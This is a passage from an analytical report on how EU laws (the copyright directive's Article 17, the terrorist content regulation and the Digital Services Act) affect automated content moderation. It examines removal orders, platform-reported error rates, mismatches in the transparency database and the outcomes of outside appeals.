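There is little evidence that these rules reduced wrongful blocking. Brieske and Peukert (2022), in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect*, investigated whether eight services, including YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, changed their terms and published copyright policies after the German act took effect. In *Reading List* (2022), the American legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet read their working paper as a sign that German user protections risked becoming a "paper tiger". But published policies are indirect evidence, because a platform can change its terms or its filter without changing the other.

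Keller thinks YouTube probably introduced the faster appeal for blocked videos in response to laws like Germany's. In October 2021 YouTube also let many more rightholders worldwide use a simpler matching tool, which finds copies automatically but leaves the decision about removal to a person. Keller sees Article 17 as the inspiration for that change, so the new law extended matching as well as limiting it.

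Worldwide dispute figures show no improvement. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of claims both before the German act and in 2025, and they won a slightly larger share of those disputes in 2025. But Germany, Austria, the Czech Republic, Sweden and Bulgaria account for a small part of YouTube's audience, so even a large improvement there might not be visible in the total. Bechtold and his colleagues found that Content ID failed to account for regional differences in copyright protection, which is a reason to doubt that such an improvement occurred. They did not test the German limits, but a system that misses such differences may also fail to apply a national 15-second rule. An inexpensive audit could settle this by uploading 14- and 16-second versions of the same clip in Germany and in France.

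The European Commission began reviewing the whole directive in 2026, and on 18 May it asked for evidence on the directive's practical impact and effectiveness (*Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). The Authors' Rights Initiative's *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026) counted 432 responses. Upload filters may not get much attention because, according to Szczepanski's *Copyright* (2026), the Commission would rather propose a separate measure on subjects such as generative AI and live piracy than reopen the 2019 text. To judge the national limits, the reviewers would need Content ID's figures for each country, which Keller asked YouTube to publish in 2021.

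## Terrorist content: what regulators and practitioners report

Hosting services publish far less about the terrorist content they remove than YouTube does about copyright claims. Their yearly reports under the 2021 regulation define terrorist content differently and often do not separate what a service's own tools found from what an authority flagged. Most of the evidence about this law therefore comes from official counts and interviews, which provide a good deal of information about the pressure on services but little about how often services remove content by mistake.

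### Orders and referrals

By the end of 2023, national authorities had issued at least 349 orders to remove terrorist content within one hour, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Only six member states had issued any. Germany sent 249, Spain 62, France 26, Austria eight, and Czechia and Romania two each. All the German orders followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and most went to Telegram. One service missed the one-hour deadline ten times.

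Authorities have since used the power more often. The Dutch authority issued about 330 removal orders in 2024 and 2025, roughly 20% of the EU total, according to WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026). That implies about 1,650 orders across the EU in two years. Some countries still hardly use the power. The Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation* reports that the Irish police issued one order in 2025.

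Authorities send far more referrals than orders. A referral alerts a service to content that may break its own rules and leaves the decision to the service. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports that member states sent 35,164 referrals and 329 orders through Europol's transmission system in 2023, about 107 referrals for every order. The Commission reports at least 14,615 referrals for the same system, which opened in July 2023, but even that is more than forty for every order.

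The regulation's safeguards do not apply to referrals. An authority that issues an order must give reasons, and the user or the service can challenge the order in court. If a service removes a post after a referral, it does so under its own rules, and the user can only complain to the service.

Services may nevertheless treat a referral as a warning that an order will follow. The European Commission reports that services have responded more readily to referrals since the regulation began to apply, and one official told FRA that this was the regulation's aim. German authorities wait 48 hours after a referral before they issue an order, according to EDRi (2024), a European network of digital rights groups. EDRi argues that this two-day wait undermines the case for a one-hour deadline.

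Germany reported a removal rate of 79.6% for 2023, so about a fifth of the content stayed up. Some services may have judged it acceptable, and others may have ignored the authorities.

### What the practitioners said

FRA staff interviewed 62 people between July 2024 and January 2025. They were officials who apply the regulation, employees of hosting services, and experts from universities and civil society. FRA promised them anonymity and does not name the countries where it held the interviews. Some of the most relevant companies refused to take part, so FRA also relied on outside experts who had worked on moderation for large services. It does not claim that its findings represent the whole EU, and it usually gives no numbers, reporting only that "some" or "most" interviewees held a view.

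Most of the officials wanted a clearer definition of terrorist content. The regulation borrows its definition from criminal law, where courts have time to examine what the accused intended. Interviewees in all three groups had particular trouble with "glorification" of terrorist acts, which the regulation treats as a form of incitement.

Some officials said this uncertainty made them more cautious, so they issued orders only in clear cases. It probably makes services more willing to remove doubtful posts, because they can cite their own, broader rules, whereas an official may have to defend a doubtful order in court.

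Company employees said that a person generally checks what a classifier flags, while matching systems remove copies of known items automatically. Other interviewees with moderation experience described exceptions. One said that during events such as large protests, a service may remove everything its tools flag and review it afterwards, which can take 24 hours.

Interviewees also doubted that human review catches many of the tools' mistakes. A classifier that looks for an organisation's name may flag a news report about the Taliban as readily as Taliban propaganda. Outsourced moderators often have 10 to 20 seconds to tell the two apart, and a quota limits how many cases they can pass to a specialist. One interviewee said that moderators who are unsure click "Remove" because "that's the safer thing", as the threshold model predicts.

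Many interviewees thought Muslims and Arabic speakers faced the greatest risk of wrongful removal. Arabic words can mean different things in different dialects, and services have less training data for some dialects. Authorities and services also rely on lists of banned organisations, most of which are jihadist.

About 84% of the orders sent through Europol's system up to March 2025 concerned jihadist content, and about 13% right-wing content. Jihadists carried out 24 of the EU's 58 terrorist attacks in 2024, including the deadliest, but the number of attacks does not measure how much propaganda each movement posts. Officials also found right-wing material harder to judge because much of it takes the form of jokes and memes. The imbalance in orders shows which content authorities focus on, but it does not measure how many lawful Arabic posts are removed.

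FRA did not measure any service's error rate, so its interviews can help explain how mistakes happen but not how common they are. The claim about Arabic has some independent support. Outside reviewers commissioned by Meta to examine its conduct during the May 2021 crisis in Israel and Palestine found that its classifier appeared to make more errors in Palestinian Arabic. Meta had also mistakenly blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest sites, because it resembled the name of a banned group. These errors happened a year before the regulation applied, so they are evidence of a weakness in the filters rather than of the law's effect.

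### How a few orders could change a filter

A removal order concerns one item, but two orders within a year can be enough for an authority to find a service "exposed" and require further measures from it. In the threshold model, this makes leaving an unlawful item up worse for the service. If it has already received one order, the next item an authority finds could lead to it being declared exposed. The service can reduce that risk by removing doubtful posts before an authority sees them, so it may filter more strictly even if no authority has told it to.

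FRA lists the services that authorities had found exposed by the end of 2024:

| Service | Country of the authority | Finding | Orders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundCloud | Germany | 2023 | 2 |
| Instagram | Ireland | Late 2024 | 23 |
| Facebook | Ireland | Late 2024 | 33 |
| X | Ireland | Late 2024 | 43 |
| TikTok | Ireland | Late 2024 | 191 |

The European Commission said it knew of no service that had been found exposed to terrorist content by the end of 2023. FRA's date for SoundCloud is more reliable because FRA cites a report by the German regulator that handled the case.

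The table also shows that a service cannot easily predict when an authority will act. The finding about SoundCloud came after two orders, while TikTok had received 191 by the end of the year in which Ireland acted. A cautious service might therefore try to avoid even a second order, but another order probably makes little difference to a service that has already received dozens.

SoundCloud is the clearest example of extensive filtering after a finding. According to EDRi, its automated tools removed 15,766 items after it had to take further measures. The German regulator considered those measures appropriate. But EDRi gives no comparable figure from before the finding, so the increase is unknown. SoundCloud was also responding to a finding rather than trying to avoid one.

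Users appealed against 100 of SoundCloud's removals (0.6%), and the company restored nine items. SoundCloud therefore accepted about 0.06% of its removals as mistakes. The true share could be far higher, as with YouTube's undisputed copyright claims. EDRi argues that the tools' false-positive rate must exceed 0.6%, but that figure counts all appeals, most of which failed. EDRi also suspects that SoundCloud judged appeals partly by its own terms, in which case it may have rejected appeals over lawful items.

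The evidence that services filter early to avoid a finding comes mainly from interviews. Some experts told FRA that large services had stepped up moderation when the Commission proposed the regulation in 2018, apparently hoping to make it unnecessary. An employee of a smaller service thought the risk of fines would lead such companies to enforce more on their own initiative. Several officials welcomed this pressure because services remove far more terrorist content themselves than authorities could flag.

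There are several reasons to doubt that early filtering is widespread:

- Large services had other reasons to filter. They were already cooperating against terrorist content before the regulation applied, especially after the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the attacker streamed live. Interviewees also said that companies now pay more attention to the Digital Services Act.
- Many small services know too little about the regulation to react to it. A project the Commission funded gathered answers from 48 services, mostly small ones, and found very limited awareness. More than half did not moderate users' content at all and said they had never encountered terrorist material.
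- Further measures need not mean a new filter. X's *TERREG Report 2025* gives its terms of use and its tools for user reports as examples of its measures.
- Some officials expected services to avoid removing too much because it would hurt their business.

Officials, companies and outside experts all describe services becoming more responsive to referrals under the threat of orders, so the evidence for that effect is fairly good. There is weaker evidence that services tighten their filters to avoid an exposure finding. Researchers could test this by comparing the change in automated removals after a service's first order with the change at similar services that received none, but the yearly reports are not detailed enough for that.

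### The Dutch authority, where people do the searching

The Netherlands applies the same regulation with very little automation. Specialists at its authority, the ATKM, search public websites by hand. Several reviewers normally assess each item, and they explicitly consider freedom of expression. The ATKM uses only binding orders, not referrals, and has never found a service to be exposed to terrorist content.

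The consultancy Ecorys evaluated this system for WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. It interviewed 28 people and studied how Germany, Ireland and Sweden organise the same work. The evaluation found no sign that the ATKM systematically ordered the removal of lawful content. Services complied with almost all of the ATKM's orders on time.

The ATKM estimates that about three-quarters of flagged content never leads to an order. Some of this content was extremist but did not clearly meet the legal definition, and some had already disappeared, for instance because the service had removed it. The figure therefore does not measure false positives. Still, the ATKM evidently issues no order for a good deal of doubtful content that a service with a low removal threshold would delete.

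The ATKM can review items carefully partly because it handles so few. Its 330 orders in two years amount to about three a week, while SoundCloud's tools removed 15,766 items after the platform's exposure finding. The ATKM probably finds only part of the terrorist content online, and some of what it finds stays up before the one-hour deadline starts, while staff assess it and check with the police that removal would not disrupt an investigation.

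The evaluation supports the claim that people can apply the regulation carefully, but no court has checked the ATKM's judgement because nobody has appealed against a Dutch order. The evaluation also focused on the ATKM's orders and did not measure how many lawful posts services removed with their own tools.

WODC nevertheless recommends that the ATKM prioritize automated detection and develop criteria for exposure findings. It also wants the government to consider allowing referrals. Automated detection would help staff find more content, and they could still review each item before issuing an order. Exposure findings and referrals would shift more of the decisions to services, and FRA's interviewees worry most about decisions made by services.

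### What the absence of appeals means

EDRi wants the EU to withdraw the regulation and rely on the Digital Services Act. It argues that a court or other independent body should review removal orders before police or other authorities issue them, and that referrals leave private companies to decide what is legal. It also fears that some of the German orders restricted lawful speech about the war in Gaza, although it does not identify a wrongful order. The Commission's report describes 27 of the German orders as targeting propaganda from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, but gives little information about the content of the other 222.

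The Commission's representative, Olivier Onidi, defended the safeguards before a European Parliament committee on 9 April 2024, as Agence Europe's *Commission gives MEPs a positive initial assessment of the regulation* reports. According to EDRi, he said there was "no evidence that the legislation has compromised individual rights". The Commission was more cautious in its written report, where it said that nobody had challenged an order, so it could not establish whether the procedures for doing so were effective.

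FRA found no court challenge to an order or other decision under the regulation by the end of 2024. Officials said this was because they targeted only obvious terrorist content. Other interviewees pointed out that services do not always tell users why a post disappeared, that a user may have to sue in a foreign country, and that a comment on current events is worth little months later. Both explanations may be partly true, and the lack of challenges is not enough to tell which matters more.

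A second safeguard has also had little use. When an authority sends an order to a service based in another member state, the authority there can review and cancel it. The officials FRA interviewed knew of no cancelled orders, but some said they trusted their foreign colleagues, and one said, "I don't always open the file to see the content."

On 26 February 2026, the Commission announced that it would conclude its own evaluation of the regulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation*. The evaluation was originally due in June 2024. FRA recommends another evaluation once users and services have used their right to go to court often enough for evaluators to judge whether it protects them.

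## Error rates that platforms publish under the Digital Services Act

Of the four laws, only the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish accuracy and possible error rates for their automated moderation. Very large platforms must do this every six months, with separate figures for each official EU language. For the second half of 2025, six of the eight largest social networks reported that action was justified for at least 96% of the items their automated systems acted on. But each company calculates its own figures, and outsiders cannot see the removed items.

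### Three ways to compute an error rate

Until 2025, each platform chose its own formula for calculating its error rate, and that choice could affect the published rate more than the quality of the filter did. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly under the platform's own rules. Fifty users appeal, and 20 of them win.

- If staff re-examine a random sample of the removals and spot every mistake, the error rate is about 10%.
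- If the platform counts successful appeals as a share of all appeals, it is 40%.
- If the platform counts successful appeals as a share of all removals, it is 2%.

TikTok changed its error-rate formula within months. The rate was about 6% in its *DSA Transparency report September 2023*, which counted the videos and ads that TikTok reinstated after an appeal, apparently as a proportion of those that users had appealed. It was 1.4% in the *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023*, which used the proportion of decisions that TikTok overturned across a broader range of automated actions. The rate could have fallen this far even if the filter had not improved.

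Instagram published an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compares this with TikTok's 1.4% and concludes that such comparisons are unreliable without standard definitions.

Random sampling is the best of the three methods because it also finds mistakes that nobody appealed against.

### What the common template changed

Europalov's *Digitale tjenester i det indre marked* summarises a Commission regulation of 4 November 2024 that introduced templates for platforms' transparency reports. The templates took effect on 1 July 2025, and platforms published the first harmonised reports in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Platforms now fill in machine-readable files with common categories, and must give the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated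 systems. Recall is the share of prohibited items that a system catches.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected these files from the eight largest social networks in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The platforms reported the first three columns of figures below, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
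|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | roughly 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
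| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

If a platform calculates all three measures from the same set of items, they also determine what share of that set broke the rules. Call this share v, and write A for accuracy, P for precision and R for recall. The system misses v(1 − R) of all items and wrongly flags vR(1 − P)/P. Together these make up the inaccurate share, 1 − A, so

v = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

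The reported accuracy rates differ so much that the platforms cannot have measured accuracy in the same way. Facebook seems to have used a set of posts in which violations were rare, as they are among all posts. Software can miss almost half the violations in such a set and still score close to 100%. TikTok's set apparently consisted almost entirely of violating items, so its accuracy of 91.8% is very little evidence of how its software treats ordinary videos.

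Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of decisions. If its software caught 950 of 1,000 violating items with a precision of 94%, it wrongly flagged about 61 others. Even if it made no other correct decisions, it would have been right in 950 of 1,061 cases, an accuracy of about 90%, but Snapchat reported 84%.

YouTube reported that its software caught 0.15% of violations in user content (its recall), so the software's accuracy is what it would have scored by removing nothing. The recall figure is hard to believe. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions against user content on its own initiative in those six months. If software took even half of them, a recall of 0.15% would mean that more than eight billion items broke YouTube's rules. YouTube probably calculated recall in some unusual way.

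### TikTok's wrongful removals

Precision is the most useful of the three measures for counting wrongful removals. According to Social Media Today, a trade news site, TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU from July to December 2025. TikTok reported that its automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The file it submitted to the Commission also gives a precision of 0.976. This implies:

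112 million × 0.938 ≈ 105 million automated removals

105 million × (1 − 0.976) ≈ 2.5 million wrongful removals

That is about 13,700 a day. TikTok's file also lists 93.8% as its recall, so the figure may be the share of violating items that the software caught, rather than the share of all removals that were automated. The result would then be 2.6 million, which is nearly the same.

The 2.5 million wrongful removals must include content other than videos, and many may be comments. The removal total covers videos, livestreams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. For the previous six months, TikTok (2025) counted about 27.8 million removals under its Community Guidelines. The total probably rose fourfold more because comments were included than because moderation became stricter. The calculation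 assumes that the software is as precise with comments as with videos.

The total also excludes many other restrictions. TikTok's report lists 258.69 million actions it took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, more than twice the number of removals. These presumably include account suspensions and limits on who can see a post. If software took the same share of these actions as it did of removals, and with the same precision, about 5.8 million were wrong.

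How TikTok confirmed its decisions matters more. If staff checked a random sample, 2.5 million is a fair estimate of the removals that were wrong under TikTok's own rules. If TikTok counted every removal it did not later reverse as correct, 2.5 million is closer to a minimum, because few people will appeal the deletion of a comment.

The same uncertainty affects the trend. TikTok reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. If this was the share of removals that it did not reverse, the error rate rose from 0.8% to 2.4% in the second half of the year. But TikTok began counting comments and using the template in that period, and either change could explain the rise. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed around 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. If the error rate was still 2.4%, about 2.3 million of the automated removals were wrong.

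### What precision leaves out

A platform can achieve high precision by letting software act only in easy cases. TikTok has said it removes content automatically when violations are "the most clear-cut" and sends uncertain cases to moderators, who concentrate on subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The 97.6% covers only the software's decisions and excludes mistakes by moderators, who decide the cases where lawful and unlawful speech are hardest to tell apart.

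Recall should show how much the software misses, but it is hard to measure because a platform can only count violations that nobody noticed by checking a random sample of everything users post. TikTok's recall equals the share of violating content that its software handled, and a very high share of the items in its figures are violations. Both facts suggest that TikTok counted only violations that its software or staff had found, in which case a violating video that neither found would not lower its recall.

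Averages can also hide poor performance in particular languages. If a language accounts for 1% of removals and the software's precision in it is 70%, the overall figure falls by less than 0.3 percentage points. Facebook and Instagram were the only platforms to report on all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn covered 22, although Trujillo and colleagues elsewhere describe its figures as broken down by country. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

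Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language, because those for a country like Belgium mix Dutch, French and German. Snapchat explained that it generally does not track the language of content. Even full compliance would leave out Arabic, because it is not an official EU language. Arabic was the language that most worried the practitioners whom the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed about terrorist content.

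Error rates also vary by type of content. By YouTube's own count, about 14% of its automated actions on user content were wrong, compared with 4% for ads. This difference is visible only because YouTube reported ads separately, which the template did not require. TikTok reported a single figure, which might hide a similar gap between videos and comments.

The largest omission from these error rates is whether the removed material was lawful. TikTok says its rules sometimes go beyond local law, and they ban some lawful material, including certain gory or disturbing videos. When its automated systems remove a lawful video that breaks these rules, the removal counts among the roughly 102.5 million correct ones. TikTok states that its terms are the basis for every action it takes on its own initiative, but just over a hundred of its entries for such actions in the EU's public database cited illegality.

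Snapchat was the only platform that systematically marked when content that broke its terms was also illegal. It marked the content as illegal in 28.9% of cases. The other seven platforms provide no comparable figure.

A platform that broadens its rules can remove more lawful posts without lowering its precision, so high precision does not refute the prediction that penalties cause over-removal.

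### Two sets of figures for the same decisions

The European Commission opened the public DSA Transparency Database in September 2023. Platforms must submit a copy of each statement of reasons they give to a user. One entry, the Commission's *Statement of reason details*, concerns a video posted on 8 May 2026. The platform detected the video automatically but recorded its decision as "Not Automated". It chose the category "Negative effects on civic discourse or elections" and entered "N/A" under illegality.

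The entries describe decisions without including the content, so readers can't use them to judge whether a removal was right, but they can check whether a platform counts its decisions consistently. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million entries from the second half of 2025 and compared them with the eight platforms' reports. This table shows, in millions, the actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

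| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

The two sources should match. For Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's ads, they differ by less than 10%, but more than a third of TikTok's reported actions are missing from the database. Late filing can explain only part of this gap. TikTok submitted entries a median of 17.6 days after its decisions, so some entries for December decisions came too late, but entries for June decisions that arrived in July would have partly made up for them.

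The figures for actions that followed users' notices of illegal content are just as inconsistent. Snapchat filed 1,755,538 such actions in the database but reported only 2,961. It may have filed some of its own-initiative actions under the wrong heading, but that would account for less than a tenth of the own-initiative actions missing from the database. X reported 388,095 actions after notices, but the database contains none from X under that heading.

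Platforms also give inconsistent accounts of their automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as manual, which the researchers consider implausible because it had dealt with practically every item on the day a user posted it.

Any estimate of how many mistakes the software makes multiplies an error rate by the number of automated decisions, and these contradictions put that number in doubt for several platforms. The contradictions do not prove that the published precision figures are wrong.

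### Instagram's totals

Sekwenz and colleagues tested Instagram's disclosures more closely, using its first four DSA reports, which all predate the template. They checked whether the figures in each report added up, matched the database, and made sense over time.

In its first report, Instagram reported 76.3 million content removals, but the listed categories added up to only 4.9 million. It said the total included "other violations" but did not say what the remaining 71.4 million were. Many may have been spam, since the next report added a spam category with 29.6 million removals. By the fourth report, total removals had fallen 91%, to 6.8 million, again without an explanation. Readers could not tell how much of the drop came from changes in how strictly Instagram moderated and how much came from changes in counting.

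The number of terminated accounts also differed between the reports and the database. The first period is of little use because the database opened only near the end of that period.

| Period | Terminations in Instagram's report | Terminations in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Second report | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third report | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth report | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

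In the last period, the database contains more terminations than the reports, so Instagram was not simply leaving terminations out of the database. Over all three periods, the database contains about 12.5% fewer terminations than the reports, a much smaller gap than in either of the first two periods. Late entries would produce this pattern. Different definitions may also have contributed, since Instagram's reports refer to account "terminations" and its database entries to account "restrictions".

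### Moderation around the 2024 elections

Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, tried to use the database to find out whether platforms moderated differently around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They analysed 1.58 billion statements of reasons from the same eight platforms, covering March to October, but the totals they give for each platform add up to only about 1.33 billion.

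The researchers plotted the number of decisions each day and the average time between a post's publication and the platform's action. Neither changed clearly around the elections. They then compared several spikes with the days before and after, looking for differences in the type of content and the reason for the restriction.

Most spikes remained unexplained. On 10 May, TikTok suspended a large number of accounts but gave only generic reasons. On 21 July, YouTube automatically restricted many ads for "other restricted businesses", a category that might include services connected with elections. Only a LinkedIn spike on 11 September was clearly about the elections, because LinkedIn had chosen the specific category for harm to civic debate. It concerned comments posted about 45 days earlier.

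Shahi and his colleagues could not tell whether the platforms left their moderation unchanged for the elections or the vague categories hid a change. The same vagueness would make it hard to find out whether a filter wrongly removes political satire, for example, more often than other posts, because a platform can record both kinds of removal as a general breach of its terms.

### Proposed changes and the Commission's position

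Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to make more database fields compulsory, especially those on the grounds for a decision. They also want separate fields for actions against content and against accounts, and clear definitions of full and partial automation. Software should check each report against the template before publication, which would have caught platforms that reported by country. If a platform cannot supply a figure in the required form, they would let it use an approved alternative instead of improvising. Sekwenz and colleagues would make platforms use the risk assessments that the DSA already requires to address mismatches between their disclosures.

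Most of these proposals would make the figures more consistent but not more accurate. A platform could fill in every field correctly and still report a precision that outsiders cannot reproduce. To interpret the figure, readers would need to know how the platform chose items to check, how many it chose, who checked them and which rules the checkers applied.

In a news item, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2 March 2026), the European Commission argued that the template makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation across platforms, and that matching categories now allow large-scale checks of the reports against the database. The comparison of the eight platforms supports the second claim, since the researchers could run those checks and found the mismatches, but it counts against the first, because a platform's volume can depend heavily on which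 of its two disclosures a reader uses.

The news item predates that comparison, and the Commission does not seem to have responded directly to the researchers' proposals. The Commission points to another part of the DSA, under which approved researchers can apply for platforms' internal data. A random sample of 10,000 automated removals would be enough to estimate an error rate of 2.4% to within about 0.3 percentage points, and lawyers could judge whether the same items broke the law. But according to earlier research that Trujillo and his colleagues cite, researchers have so far had substantial difficulty getting access.

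## Appeals and independent audits under the Digital Services Act

Under the DSA, users can challenge individual moderation decisions, and very large platforms must hire an outside firm every year to audit their compliance. Appeals and audits provide a limited check on platforms' self-reported error rates. Reviewers see only disputed decisions, and auditors have mostly examined whether platforms follow procedures and report what they should.

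### Complaints to the platform and to outside bodies

A user who disagrees with a platform's decision can complain to the platform free of charge. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures from February 2026 showing that users had contested 165 million decisions this way and that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%.

The user can also take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The platform must engage with the process in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

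Few disputes reach an outside body. Pingen reports that these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. That count probably covers a short period or only some of the cases, because one body alone, Appeals Centre Europe, had more than 3,300 disputes within its scope between November 2024 and August 2025. It made 10,285 decisions in its latest reporting year, which is still very few compared with 165 million internal complaints.

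### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

The most detailed figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre is free for users and handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month as in the first.

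The centre's reviewers check whether the platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions based on human rights. If a lawful post breaks those rules, they will find that the platform was right to remove it. The centre does not take cases about copyright or about whether content is illegal.

To judge a case, the centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform does not supply it within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default, without considering the merits. Defaults made up 72% of the year's decisions. The default figures below for the three types of dispute are approximate.

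| Type of dispute | Decided on the merits | Platform overturned on the merits | Decided by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content removed | 591 | 52% | 1,200 |
| Content left up | 2,160 | 63% | 1,100 |
| Account suspended | under 150 | 35% | 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

If defaults counted as defeats, platforms would have lost 88% of all cases, but a default is not evidence that the platform made a mistake. Defaults were least common in disputes about content left up, because reviewers can follow the user's link to the post. They can't see a removed post or a suspended account unless the platform cooperates. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. In Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*, the centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes,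 says platforms often blame "operational limitations".

The missing posts make the 52% for removed content uncertain. The true share of mistakes among these disputes was between about 17%, if the platforms were right in every removal the centre could not review, and about 84%, if they were wrong in all of them.

The next table breaks down the decisions on the merits by platform. The centre gave no figure for content that YouTube removed.

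| Platform | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned | Hate-speech cases among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 187 of 341 (55%) | 329 of 599 (55%) | 235 of 385 (61%) |
| Instagram | 78 of 167 (47%) | 547 of 770 (71%) | 418 of 565 (74%) |
| TikTok | 41 of 83 (49%) | 353 of 564 (63%) | 242 of 291 (83%) |
| YouTube | – | 121 of 227 (53%) | 111 of 192 (58%) |

The centre overturned 70% of the 1,433 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech, but 45% of the 77 decisions to remove posts as hate speech. The share overturned also varied by subject. For removals, the centre overturned 65% of decisions about restricted goods and services and 48% of those about nudity. For content left up, it overturned 75% of decisions about violence and crime and 31% of those about misinformation.

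Hughes attributes many of the mistakes to poor understanding of context and limited language expertise. He also says users evade automated detection by replacing slurs with symbols or mixing alphabets.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Users are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so mistakes are more common among disputed decisions than among all decisions. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 10,000 of them (1%) wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly treated users appeal, they file 1,000 appeals. If 0.1% of the other 990,000 users appeal, they add 990, for a total of 1,990, or about one appeal for every 500 removals. A reviewer who decides every case correctly will reverse 1,000 of the 1,990 disputed decisions, or about half, even though 99% of the removals were right.

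More generally, let e be the error rate and k the number of times likelier a wrongly treated user is to appeal than a rightly treated one. The reversal rate is then

r = ek / (ek + 1 − e).

A reversal rate of 50% implies that e = 1/(k + 1). In the example, k is 100, so the error rate is just under 1%. The error rate would be 10% if k were 9, and 50% if everyone were equally likely to appeal (k = 1). The published figures are not enough to determine k.

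The internal complaints show how much the rates can differ. The Commission's public database already held more than nine billion moderation decisions in 2025, according to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a legal study of the first audits. If the 165 million complaints concerned decisions of this kind, users contested less than 2% of all decisions, and platforms reversed less than 0.6% of all decisions in response. The true error rate could still be much higher, because most users never complained.

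Disputes over content that platforms left up are selected differently. Three anti-hate-speech organisations brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 that the centre reviewed: digiQ in Slovakia, Never Again in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. Many such groups bring cases partly to document systemic risks, so they have good reason to choose clear violations. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of digiQ's cases, 64% of Never Again's and 67% of the Media Diversity Institute's. Differences in overturn rates between platforms may therefore partly reflect which organisations reported posts on each one.

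Because of this selection, the higher reversal rate for content left up (63% against 52%) is poor evidence that platforms more often err by leaving content up than by removing it. The hate-speech cases do show that platforms leave up many posts that break their own rules, even after someone has reported them. Most of digiQ's cases concerned posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed.

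### Whether platforms follow the decisions

Appeals Centre Europe had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from these three organisations, but knew of only "a handful" that platforms had carried out. In the other cases, the platforms rejected the decision or did not reply. The centre cannot give a compliance rate for all its cases because platforms do not consistently tell it how they acted on its decisions.

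Some users get their content restored. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the photo in March 2026, after the centre ruled against the company. The centre takes 65 days on average to decide.

In Fiala and Husovec's laboratory game, charging providers for wrongful removals made them less willing to remove items, but the game's dispute body issued binding rulings and students used it almost whenever they could. The centre overturned 41 TikTok removals in a year, while TikTok's own figures imply about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months. Even if TikTok had paid 100 euros for each of the 1,738 eligible disputes about its decisions, the total would be only a few cents per wrongful removal. Outside appeals are therefore unlikely to have changed how TikTok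 sets its filters, although they may help the users who win.

### How the yearly audits work

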